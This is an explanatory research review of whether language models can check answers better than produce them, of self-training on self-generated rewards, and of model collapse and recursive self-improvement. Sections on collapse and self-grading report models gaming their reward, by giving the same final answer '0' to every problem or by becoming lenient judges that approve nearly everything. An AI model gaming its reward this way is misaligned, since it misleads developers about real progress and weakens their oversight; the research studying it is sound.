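Checking may be easier partly because a verdict needs only one word, while a name needs several tokens in the right order. If "Hoibalbali" takes five tokens and the model has an 80% chance of getting each one right, it will produce the whole name only 33% of the time. A weak memory that the two names belong together could be enough for the model to approve the pair.

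The test may also have made judging too easy. The false statements that Davidson and colleagues describe pair an invented cure with a real disease, such as malaria. A model could reject "Hoibalbali cures malaria" because its training text about malaria never mentions Hoibalbali, without recalling what Hoibalbali does cure. Swapping the cures of two invented diseases would have better tested whether the model had learned the facts.

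### Share indexes, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control the training of commercial models, so they compared facts that people write about more or less often. They asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They also asked the models to judge whether true and false versions of these facts were correct. To make the false versions, they changed index values by up to 2%, basketball scores by up to 10 points and two of the lottery numbers by up to 20.

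The models did best on the index, which gets the most coverage, and worst on the lottery. Within each dataset, they generally did better on recent events. The researchers describe three stages as facts become more recent and better covered: the models can neither produce nor judge them, then can judge but not produce them, and finally can do both. The difference between datasets is weak evidence for this, since a lottery draw is six numbers and an index value is one. The change over time within each dataset is more convincing.

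GPT 5.4 was clearly better at checking the scores of basketball games from around 2013 than at producing them. It produced the right score half the time, but approved 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. If Alice remembers a score correctly and Bob doesn't, and GPT 5.4 checks each score separately, it would approve only Alice's 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time, assuming its two verdicts are independent. In the remaining cases it would approve both or neither.

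A fair comparison has to allow for guessing, because random guessing gets half the verdicts right but almost never produces a correct basketball score. A model that could produce half the scores and guessed its verdicts on the rest would judge 75% of the statements correctly. GPT 5.4 judged 84% correctly, so it apparently recognised some scores that it couldn't produce.

This advantage disappears when the results are averaged over all three datasets and all years. The last column of the table shows what each model would score if it judged perfectly whenever it could produce the answer and guessed the rest of the time.

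| Model | Answers produced correctly | Statements judged correctly | Expected with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |

Davidson and colleagues report a gap of 28 points for GPT 5.4 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these figures aren't corrected for guessing. Recognition could still help on some questions despite the corrected averages. GPT 5.4 did better than expected on basketball games from around 2013, so it must have done worse than expected on other questions.

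Some of the correct verdicts may also have required only part of the answer. Changing both scores by up to 10 points can make the wrong team win, so a model that had learned only which team won could reject many false scores. Such partial knowledge helps in judging a false answer only if the answer conflicts with it.

More reasoning didn't help much. When GPT 5.4's reasoning effort was raised from low to medium, it still produced the correct answer 45% of the time. It accepted more true statements (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61%, down from 64%). Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. They compared reasoning with no reasoning, so the first few steps may provide most of the benefit.

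GPT 5.4 nano also often declined to answer questions on the less covered subjects, but none of the models ever declined to judge an answer. Nano's verdicts were worse than guessing, so its training to decline questions evidently didn't carry over to judging answers.

### Why "London" is a better test than "Banana"

As Davidson and colleagues point out, a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London". Suppose a model answers "Paris" half the time and "London" the other half. When asked to judge, it approves "Paris" 90% of the time, "London" 60% of the time and "Banana" never. Its score as a judge is

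score = (1 − α) × P(approves the true answer) + α × P(rejects the false answer)

where α is the share of proposed answers that are false. If half are false and the false ones are all "Banana", the model scores 95%. If they are all "London", it scores 65%. Nothing about the model has changed, but its advantage over producing the answer has fallen from 45 points to 15.

The score also depends on how often the proposed answers are wrong. If users propose "Paris" 90% of the time and "London" 10% of the time, the model scores 85%, which is lower than the 90% it would score by approving every answer. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a judge that always gives the more common verdict.

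A model that judges its own answers never has to reject "Banana", because it never writes that answer. All its errors are "London", and 40% of the answers it approves will still be wrong. In general, a model's own errors are the false answers it found plausible enough to write, and it judges them with the same parameters that made them seem plausible. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* similarly suggested in 2022 that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers. It also found that models of all sizes could judge the answers of smaller models more easily.

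Later work supports this. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging answers from other model families. A model also approved more of another model's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that, on hard maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

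A model from another family isn't fully independent either. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash approved the same false index value about 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

The choice of false answers may also explain why Song and colleagues found no factual gap when Davidson and colleagues did. Song and colleagues' models had to judge their own errors, while the others judged false answers that researchers had made. Davidson and colleagues suggest instead that the facts in Natural Questions were so well covered that models had learned both to produce and to judge them, but this is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 41%.

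Models can sometimes detect their own factual errors. In the trivia experiment by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, keeping only the answers that Gemma 3 27B approved would have raised its accuracy from 75.5% to about 82%. But this figure pools all the questions, so part of the gain could come from rejecting answers to hard questions. Rejecting those answers doesn't help the model choose a better answer to any of the questions.

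### When the right answer changes

In the last phase of their experiment, Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned the invented facts and trained them on the same sentences with new answers. The models soon produced the new answers and almost never the old ones. But when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the old and the new. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

The training never included a statement that the old answer was wrong. When a model learns to produce a new name, the old name has to lose probability because the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1. Separate yes-or-no questions about the two names have no such limit, so a model can learn to answer yes for the new name without learning to answer no for the old one.

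A model can be right to approve both answers. A disease can have two cures, and nothing in the training sentences seems to rule this out for Blue Striped Axzazari. An old answer may also still be right for an earlier date. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) treats old facts this way. After training with its method, a model gave the old answer to 95% of questions about the earlier period, up from 78%. Approving both answers would therefore be most clearly wrong when a question has only one right answer and states a date.

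The Billboard Hot 100 music chart meets both conditions, since only one song holds a given position each week. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether a song had held a certain position in a certain week. Some false claims named a song that had held that position in a nearby week, and others named a random song from the top 10. Both models rejected false claims less often when the song came from a nearby week. For GPT 5.4, the effect was about the size of a fall from 80% to 70%. It was strongest for songs from one week away.

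This resembles double acceptance, but confusion between similar facts could also explain it. Gemini 3 Flash made the error about as often with songs that reached the position later as with songs that had held it earlier. If the errors came from old facts that remained after an update, the earlier songs should have caused more of them. GPT 5.4 did make more errors with songs from earlier weeks.

A model trained on a new answer doesn't always stop producing the old one, either. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes a small Qwen model trained on altered versions of facts. For 37% of the facts it had known, it gave the old answer to some prompts and the new answer to others. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) compares four ways of updating a larger Qwen model. The model gave the old answer in under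 10% of responses with each method, and in under 3% with the best one.

### What double acceptance means for a model that judges itself

Suppose an updated model still gives the old answer 10% of the time and, as a judge, approves the old and new answers equally often. Then h equals m in the formula for the gap, so the gap is zero. About 10% of the answers the model keeps will be out of date, however many it writes and filters. For this fact, the model is better at producing than at judging, because it produces the right answer 90% of the time but can't distinguish it from the old one as a judge.

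Models learn to judge an answer before they learn to produce it, and the first ability survives later training better. This is useful while a fact remains true, but it makes the problem worse once the fact changes, because the model still approves the old answer. If developers used the model's judgments to choose training data, they could include outdated statements along with current ones.

A model could notice part of the problem without outside help. If it approves two different songs for the same chart position in the same week, at least one approval must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which answer to keep. Asking the model to choose between the two might work better than asking about each separately, since it already tends to produce the newly learned one. Davidson and colleagues didn't test this. Even if it worked, the model would be choosing the answer it had learned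 most recently, which is right only if the later training data was more accurate.

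## What happens when a model trains on its own judgements?

A model that judges its own answers better than chance can improve its results by discarding the ones it judges wrong, but it has to repeat this process for every new question. Training the model on its own judgements could make the improvement permanent. This requires a self-generated reward, a training signal that a program computes from the model's outputs without information about which answers are right.

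### The training loop

Most methods of this kind repeat four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question in a batch.
2. A program scores the answers using only the model's own outputs.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely.
4. The updated model answers a new batch of questions.

The methods differ mainly in how they score answers. With majority voting, an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer in its group, and 0 otherwise. Other methods reward answers that the model gave with high confidence, or have the model grade each answer.

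Suppose we ask a model 11 times where Obama was born, and it says "Honolulu" seven times and "Chicago" four times. If the most common answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0, the average reward is 7/11, or 0.64. If training scores each answer by its reward minus this average, "Honolulu" gets +0.36 and "Chicago" gets −0.64, so "Honolulu" becomes more likely. If the model had said "Chicago" seven times, the same calculation would have made "Chicago" more likely.

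### What a vote does to the odds

Suppose a question has two options and the model chooses the right one 60% of the time. The chance that most of 11 samples are right is

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), summed over k from 6 to 11

which is about 75%. If the model chooses the right option only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. More samples make both results more extreme. With 101 samples, the two figures are about 98% and 2%.

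Now suppose that training makes the model choose each option as often as the vote did, and that the loop then repeats.

| Accuracy at the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 40% | 25% | 3% | nearly 0% |

The loop therefore pushes the model towards the answer it already favours on each question. Average accuracy rises only if that answer is right on enough questions. For example, a model might answer correctly 60% of the time on some questions and 40% of the time on the rest, where it favours a wrong answer. If the first group makes up 70% of the questions, accuracy rises from 54% to 70% once the model always gives its favoured answer. If the two groups are the same size, accuracy stays at 50%.

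When a question has many possible answers, a model can be wrong more often and voting will still pick the right answer, because that answer only needs more votes than any single wrong one. If a model solves a maths problem 30% of the time, the right answer will usually win when the other attempts are scattered over dozens of wrong numbers, but not when most of them repeat the same mistake.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that continued training on majority votes drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. This could make hallucinations harder to detect. In the earlier example of a minor painter, a model gave Lyon as the birthplace seven times in ten, and the disagreement among its answers was a sign of uncertainty. Training on the vote would lead it to answer "Lyon" every time, removing that sign even if the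 painter came from Nice.

### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that self-training makes a model's "hidden knowledge" easier to reach by moving probability towards the responses that the model itself scores most highly. They call this sharpening, and accept that it cannot create information that isn't already in the model.

Knowledge can be hidden in this sense because finding a model's most probable response can be hard, even though computing the probability of any given response is easy. Suppose a model begins an answer with "The" 60% of the time and "In" 40% of the time. After "The", ten continuations are equally probable, so each complete response has a probability of 6%. After "In", one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete response has a probability of 36%. A program that always picks the most probable next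 token starts with "The" and misses the 36% response.

Huang and colleagues mainly analyse a reward equal to the logarithm of the whole response's probability. One way to use it is to sample many responses, keep the most probable and train the model on it. Another is reinforcement learning with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of reinforcement learning with this reward is

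new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

With β at 1, this squares the probabilities, so a 60–40 split between two responses becomes 69–31. With β at 0.25, it becomes 88–12. This is like lowering the temperature, but for whole responses instead of single tokens.

In experiments with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses often worked better than taking the most probable token at each step. Training on the chosen responses also improved the models it was tested on. But sampling can only find a good response if the original model gives it enough probability, a condition called coverage. If the right response has a probability of 1 in 1,000, only about 5% of batches of 50 will contain it. In theory, reinforcement learning that explores unusual responses can work without coverage.

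These theorems concern how to reach the response with the highest self-generated reward. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming this response is also a good one. The assumption held reasonably well on maths problems, where one model's correct solutions tended to be more probable than its wrong ones. It would fail for the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues studied, because LLaMA gave those about as much probability as its correct answers.

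### Improvement, then collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues ran the majority-vote loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The researchers trained separate copies on three collections of maths problems. They compared these with copies trained on the true answers by testing both on competition problems outside the training sets.

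On two of the collections, MATH and past problems from the AIME competition, training on the voted answers worked about as well as training on the true answers. On the third, the difficult DAPO collection, the model improved at a similar rate at first. Its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance of the copy trained on true answers, and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the problems.

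The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward, since 32 identical answers always agree.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions with the same kind of reward. On one question about preparing a sucrose solution and another about the maximum speed of a wheel, the model worked out the correct answers in its reasoning, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but gave "0" as its final answer to both. All its samples agreed on 0, so it earned the full reward.

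Sharpening each question separately can't explain this result, because "0" was presumably not the original model's most common answer to the sucrose question. But the model uses the same parameters for all questions, so a habit rewarded on some questions can spread to the rest.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- Stopping early worked if they tracked accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers. For DAPO, 1% of the problems was enough.
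- Taking the votes once, from the original model, kept training stable and worked about as well as updating them. A constant final answer earns little reward when the labels can't change to match it.
- Training on only the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three passes through the problems. The researchers could choose this third without true answers, by selecting the problems on which the model's samples agreed most.

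### Why wrong votes can do little harm

Before it collapses, the loop can work well even when many of the votes are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by the combined effect of a whole batch. Each question contributes a small change to the parameters, and training applies the sum of these changes. They found that almost all of the change in the model's output on a question came from the other questions in the batch, and less than 1% came from the question itself.

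Suppose a batch has 256 questions, with 180 right votes and 76 wrong ones, and each right vote moves the parameters one step north. If the wrong votes each move them one step in an unrelated direction, the wrong steps mostly cancel, leaving only about √76, or 9 steps, and the combined update is about 3 degrees off course. If all 76 wrong votes move the parameters east, the update is 23 degrees off.

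Real updates from different questions have much less in common than this, even when all the votes are right. Wilson and colleagues therefore derive a more general formula for R, the size of the off-course part of the update relative to the update that true answers would give:

R² = ε × (s_e/s_g)² × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here B is the number of questions, and ε is the share with wrong votes. For a single question, s_e is the typical size of the off-course error, and s_g is the typical size of the update with the true answer. The average alignment between different questions is ρ_e for the errors and ρ_g for the true-answer updates. An alignment of zero means that the errors or updates are unrelated.

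A larger batch averages out unrelated errors but leaves most of the effect of aligned ones. Suppose 30% of votes are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02. With 256 questions, R is 0.22 if the errors are unrelated and 0.35 if they are as aligned as the true-answer updates. With 100 times as many questions, R falls to 0.02 for unrelated errors but only to 0.30 for aligned ones.

The researchers measured these quantities in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B-Base, errors from wrong votes were about as unrelated to each other as the updates from a random reward. In this model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the 256 questions. The researchers estimated that the combined update still increased expected accuracy on 82% of those questions.

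They also tested what happens when the errors do share a direction. The table shows how closely the average updates from several rewards matched those from true answers, using the same set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A similarity of 1 means the average updates point the same way, though sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Similarity to true-answer update |
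|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers, with random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers, with flips that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True answers, with more flips that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| The model's confidence, adjusted for length | not applicable | 0.97 |
| Response length alone | not applicable | −0.42 |

The length-dependent flips withheld rewards from the longest correct responses and gave them to the shortest wrong ones. These errors favour shorter responses on every question, so at a rate of 20% they do far more damage than random errors at the same rate. Krestnikov found a similar pattern in small transformers, which learned the truth when the mistakes were scattered but usually not when they followed a single false rule. Rewarding confidence was only slightly worse than voting here, but its similarity fell to between 0.76 and 0.79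 in two Llama models.

Wilson and colleagues predict that voting will fail where many people share a misconception. They did not test this, and the effect probably depends on how many of the model's answers the misconception affects. A model that has learned that heavy objects fall faster would make related mistakes on many physics questions, and these mistakes would accumulate. The myth that people use only 10% of their brains affects few questions and might do little damage elsewhere.

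But the loop wouldn't correct the myth either. In maths, wrong votes do little harm because the same methods apply to many problems, so right votes on some questions help with others. This happens much less with isolated facts. Learning where one painter was born hardly helps a model work out where another was born, so right votes in the rest of the batch probably can't make up for a wrong vote about either.

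### How much true answers add

Training on votes and training on true answers can give different results after many steps, even if both push the model in the same direction at each step. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each. On 500 maths problems, votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 percentage points, and true answers raised it by 26.2. But the accuracy of the majority among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers.

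Most of the gain from voting was therefore sharpening, meaning that single answers more often matched a majority answer that was already correct. Some majority answers also improved. Among the hardest problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of these had a correct one afterwards, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model had not trained on these problems, so training on votes from other problems must have helped.

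Training on majority votes also made the model more overconfident. On the training problems, the average share of answers that agreed with the majority exceeded accuracy by 9 percentage points at the start of training and by 15 at the end. When the model was trained with true answers instead, the difference stayed at 9 to 10 points.

These runs were too short to explain the collapse on DAPO. They used about 5,000 questions, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after roughly 6,400 to 9,600. That model had not yet seen every DAPO problem once, so repetition can't have caused its collapse. Its batches of 16 questions may have been too small for the effects of wrong votes to cancel out. Wilson and colleagues estimate that their main model needs more than about 40 or 50 questions per batch for this to happen. They also warn that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness,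 so the votes may not account for all the gains in either study.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ben were a knight, Ann would be one too, but then her statement would be false. So Ben is a knave, and Ann, who said so, is a knight. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

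Gemma 3 models attempted the puzzles and judged each of their solutions several times. The researchers discarded solutions that got mixed verdicts and trained each model to prefer the solutions it had approved over those it had rejected. In another version, each model revised its rejected solutions and learned from the cases where it approved the revision. The table shows accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people after one round of training on puzzles with two or three people.

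| Model size | Before training | Own verdicts (best setting) | Own verdicts with revision | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

Qi and colleagues report that models trained on their own verdicts usually score about 8 to 13 points lower than models trained on true answers. The upper figure is too high, because it compares one round of self-training with two rounds of training on true answers. With the same amount of training, the gap for the 4-billion-parameter model was 6 points after one round and 8.5 after two, when the second round used harder puzzles. For the largest model, revision nearly closed the gap.

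Self-training barely changed the share of puzzles that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, as the sharpening account predicts. Instead, it made the model more consistent at puzzles it could already solve occasionally. Gains on other tasks were also small. After the 4-billion-parameter model trained on its own verdicts about a wide range of reasoning problems, its accuracy on a standard maths test rose from 75.8% to 77.4%.

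### A judge that learns to say yes

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for open-ended requests. A model can grade its own responses to these, but training may then change how it grades. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Soft-SVeRL* with Cohere's Command R7B. Another model turned each request into a checklist, and Command R7B wrote the responses and decided which items they met. If a request asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response that does two of these gets partial credit.

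On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% after 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues call this failure "always-yes collapse", in which the model approves almost every item whether or not the response meets it. They say this happens partly because a model tends to approve the kinds of responses it is likely to write. They also point out that the same parameters write and grade the responses, so training can increase the reward by making the grading more lenient instead of improving the responses.

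Their remedy also trains the model as a judge. They trained it on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses when repeated verdicts on those responses strongly agreed. They also penalised "yes" verdicts on responses that had failed the checklist overall. With eight verdicts per item, the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. The gain was modest and depended on labels from outside the model.

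A simpler way to stop the grading from becoming more lenient is to use a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. The scores below were measured after 200 steps with different judges.

| Judge | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 73.9% |
| Frozen copy of the model | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.0% |
| Program that checks the rules exactly | 87.2% |

Judging with the frozen copy prevented collapse, but the model learned nothing useful from it. Better judges using the same checklists produced large gains, so the model was capable of improving, but its own judgement wasn't good enough to guide it.

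### Comparing stories

Asking a judge to choose the better of two responses prevents it from approving both. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used this approach for creative writing, where no program can check quality. Qwen3-4B wrote eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the model compared every pair on criteria such as plot. Each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

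The researchers added a new criterion every 100 steps, giving it half the weight and dividing the other half equally among the earlier ones. They did this because a model can learn to exploit any fixed criterion. When they trained models on one criterion alone, performance on it kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories. On average, they preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. A further comparison, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, tested which parts of the method mattered.

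| Training method | Stories preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|
| All criteria at once, absolute scores | 57.5% |
| Criteria added gradually, absolute scores | 55.7% |
| All criteria at once, comparisons | 69.6% |
| Criteria added gradually, comparisons | 73.9% |

Comparisons accounted for most of the improvement on writing tasks. On health questions, gradually adding criteria mattered more than comparisons. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because health criteria, such as whether a response lists every side effect, are easier to score without a comparison.

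This is good evidence that a model's own judgement can improve its writing. But people wrote the criteria, so the reward also contained outside information about what makes a good story. The annotators compared the trained model only with the original, so we don't know how much they would have noticed the difference between the training methods.

### Longer sums, one digit at a time

Sharpening can't help with a problem the model has almost no chance of solving. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, got around this by making the problems harder in small steps. They trained a transformer with only 14 million parameters on 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits, written backwards with the units first. The model then answered 50,000 sums with 17 digits and trained on its own answers and the original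 examples. It did the same with 18 digits, then 19, and so on.

The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although it had been given correct answers only for numbers of up to 16 digits. The original model would almost never have solved a 100-digit sum, so voting on its attempts would have been useless. But it could solve most 17-digit sums, and training on those enabled it to solve 18-digit sums. This is compatible with the claim that self-training adds no outside information, because the original examples already illustrated the rules of addition and the model learned to apply them to longer numbers.

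Multiplication and finding the shortest path through a maze were harder. Without filtering, wrong answers entered the training data and caused more wrong answers in the next round, which Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche". Filtering by answer length and majority vote prevented this. Length can reveal some errors even when the correct answer is unknown. For example, the sum of two 50-digit numbers must have 50 or 51 digits, so a 30-digit answer is wrong.

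In *Recursive Improvement*, a blog post about this work, Kellogg notes that the method needs problems that have clear answers and can get harder gradually. He also writes that adding voters drives the chance of a mistake towards zero, but this is true only if each voter is already more likely to choose the right answer than any other.

### When self-generated rewards can replace a verifier

Wilson and colleagues propose that self-generated labels can replace a verifier when a model's remaining errors are rare and specific to individual questions. For a whole training run, the other experiments suggest further conditions:

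- The right answer must already be ahead on enough questions, or the questions must get harder slowly enough to keep it ahead.
- The model must not have an easy way to increase its reward without improving its answers. Fixed labels and comparisons make this harder, but a model can still learn to exploit a fixed criterion.
- Training must stop before the reward and accuracy diverge.

Developers can't tell from the model's outputs alone whether training meets these conditions. Growing agreement among its answers could mean that the model is improving or that it is about to answer "0" to everything. Testing it on a few problems with known answers can help distinguish these cases. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. That is enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline. Self-generated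 rewards can greatly reduce the need for labels, but developers still need some labels to know when to stop training.

Rewarding agreement among a model's answers is probably a mistake when the model has never learned the fact. If ten answers name three different birthplaces, a developer could instead train the model to say "I don't know". This would make use of the model's uncertainty, but it would miss any false answer that the model gives every time.

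## Does recursive self-improvement need an objective criterion of truth?

A model can improve for a while by training on its own judgements, but its developers still need some answers they know to be right, if only to tell when to stop. Recursive self-improvement would repeat this training many times, with each system building its successor and people contributing less and less. Step 5 of the argument is that recursive self-improvement needs a criterion of truth from outside the model.

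### Sutton's verification principle

In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), Sutton argued that an AI system can build up and keep knowledge only as far as it can check that knowledge itself. Otherwise people have to find and correct its errors, so the system can't grow larger than they can understand.

Many early chess programs relied on rules that their programmers wrote for each kind of position, but the rules interacted in unexpected ways and needed constant repair. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by searching through their consequences, so nobody had to specify which moves were good.

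Deep Blue checked only some of what it relied on. It couldn't search to the end of the game, so it scored the positions it reached with a formula people had tuned. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, improved its own scoring formula but was still given the rules of backgammon. Sutton's principle therefore differs from step 5. It requires the system to do its own checking, which both programs did using rules they were given.

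In a 2026 talk, Sutton applied the idea to discovery, which he said requires variation, evaluation and selective retention. A system has to produce different options, test them and keep the ones that work. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he thinks ordinary generative AI produces new ideas but can't identify the good ones, so they get lost. He exempts AlphaGo, the theorem prover AlphaProof and the coding agent Claude Code because each has a way to evaluate what it produces. Proof steps can be checked formally, and programs can be run against tests.

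If Sutton means that language models can't evaluate their outputs at all, he is wrong. In the trivia experiment, Gemma 3 27B rejected its wrong answers far more often than its right ones. But people had already written about those facts, and Gemma was probably trained on some of that writing. A new idea is harder to evaluate because nobody has written down whether it is right. The experiments on self-correction and self-training provide little evidence about whether models can evaluate new ideas.

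### A proof that closed self-training degenerates

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, argues mathematically that a model which learns only from itself gets worse. He describes the data for each round of training as a mixture:

training data = αP + (1 − α)Q

P is the distribution of real data, Q is the distribution of the current model's outputs, and α is the share of the training signal that comes from outside. Each new model learns to imitate the mixture of P and Q. For Zenil, outside signal includes fresh human text, feedback from the environment, simulation results and outputs that an external verifier has approved.

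When α is zero, the model loses rare cases. Suppose one in every 1,000 sentences it writes mentions a certain village, and the next model trains on 1,000 of these sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the village. If the next model copies the frequencies in its sample exactly, neither it nor any later model will then mention the village. The chance that the village has disappeared rises to about 84% after ten rounds. Zenil calls this entropy decay, since entropy measures the variety of the model's outputs.

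The model also drifts. Every finite sample differs slightly from the distribution it came from, and with no outside signal, nothing pulls the model back. Suppose each round shifts the average length of its sentences by about one unit in a random direction. The average will typically be about 10 units from where it started after 100 rounds, and about 100 units away after 10,000. With a constant share of outside signal, the typical distance instead levels off at

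1 / √(1 − (1 − α)²)

units. This is about 2.3 if α is 10%, and about 7 if α is only 1%.

The proof therefore depends on α falling to zero. Zenil states this, and shows that under ideal conditions a model converges to the real distribution if α stays above some fixed minimum. He argues that the assumption fits popular accounts of the singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, because they describe systems that need less and less outside help.

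An AI can still learn from the world without help from people. If it designs an experiment, runs it and learns from the result, that result counts as outside signal under Zenil's definition, even though no person helped. The theorem rules out improvement by systems that only imitate themselves, a much narrower class than systems that work without people.

### Model collapse and what prevents it

Zenil's result builds on research into model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on model-generated data. In the 2024 *Nature* paper that introduced the term, Shumailov and colleagues trained models on the outputs of earlier models and found that rare cases disappeared first. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the effect mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

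Many early experiments replaced all the old data in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each model's outputs to the existing data. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When they replaced the data, the models got worse at predicting the original stories. After ten rounds, the smallest model wrote sentences such as "It was other." When they kept the original stories and all the later outputs, the models did as well as before or slightly better.

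The simplest case, in which each model only estimates an average, shows why. The table gives the hundredth model's expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

| What the hundredth model trains on | Share of real data | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the previous model, as many as there were real examples | 0% | 100 |
| Outputs of the previous model, 100 times as many | 0% | 5.2 |
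| The real data and the outputs of all 99 earlier models | 1% | 1.6 |

In the bottom row, the nth batch of data makes up only 1/n of the training set, so its sampling error adds 1/n² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65 however many rounds there are. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar limit for a more general model that fits a linear relationship.

Zenil cites this line of research as evidence that models remain stable when enough real data keeps arriving. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no real data after the first round, so the share of real data in the training set fell towards zero. Their models did not collapse, so a vanishing share alone does not cause it. They stayed stable because the training set still contained the outputs of the early models, which were close to the real data. Zenil's formula omits those outputs, because all the model-made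 data in it comes from the latest model.

Keeping old data doesn't always work this well. In an experiment with pictures of faces, errors still grew, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old, and details such as glasses disappeared. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) also cites a theoretical result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse can persist when real and model-made data are mixed. It suggests that long-term stability may require fresh real data in every round. Its own remedy is to train on generated images selected to preserve variety.

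Avoiding collapse is also a much weaker result than improving. Even with the best method in the table, the hundredth model has a larger error than the first.

### Can a closed system learn anything new?

Zenil also argues more generally from the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. If a model learns about the world only through its predecessor's outputs, it can't have more information about the world than its predecessor had. Zenil concludes that intelligence can't grow in a closed loop.

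The conclusion doesn't follow, because a system can become more capable without new information about the world. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, but someone who has only read the rules plays badly. Much of what a player learns from practice is how to work out what the rules imply. The small transformer that learned to add longer and longer numbers improved in the same way.

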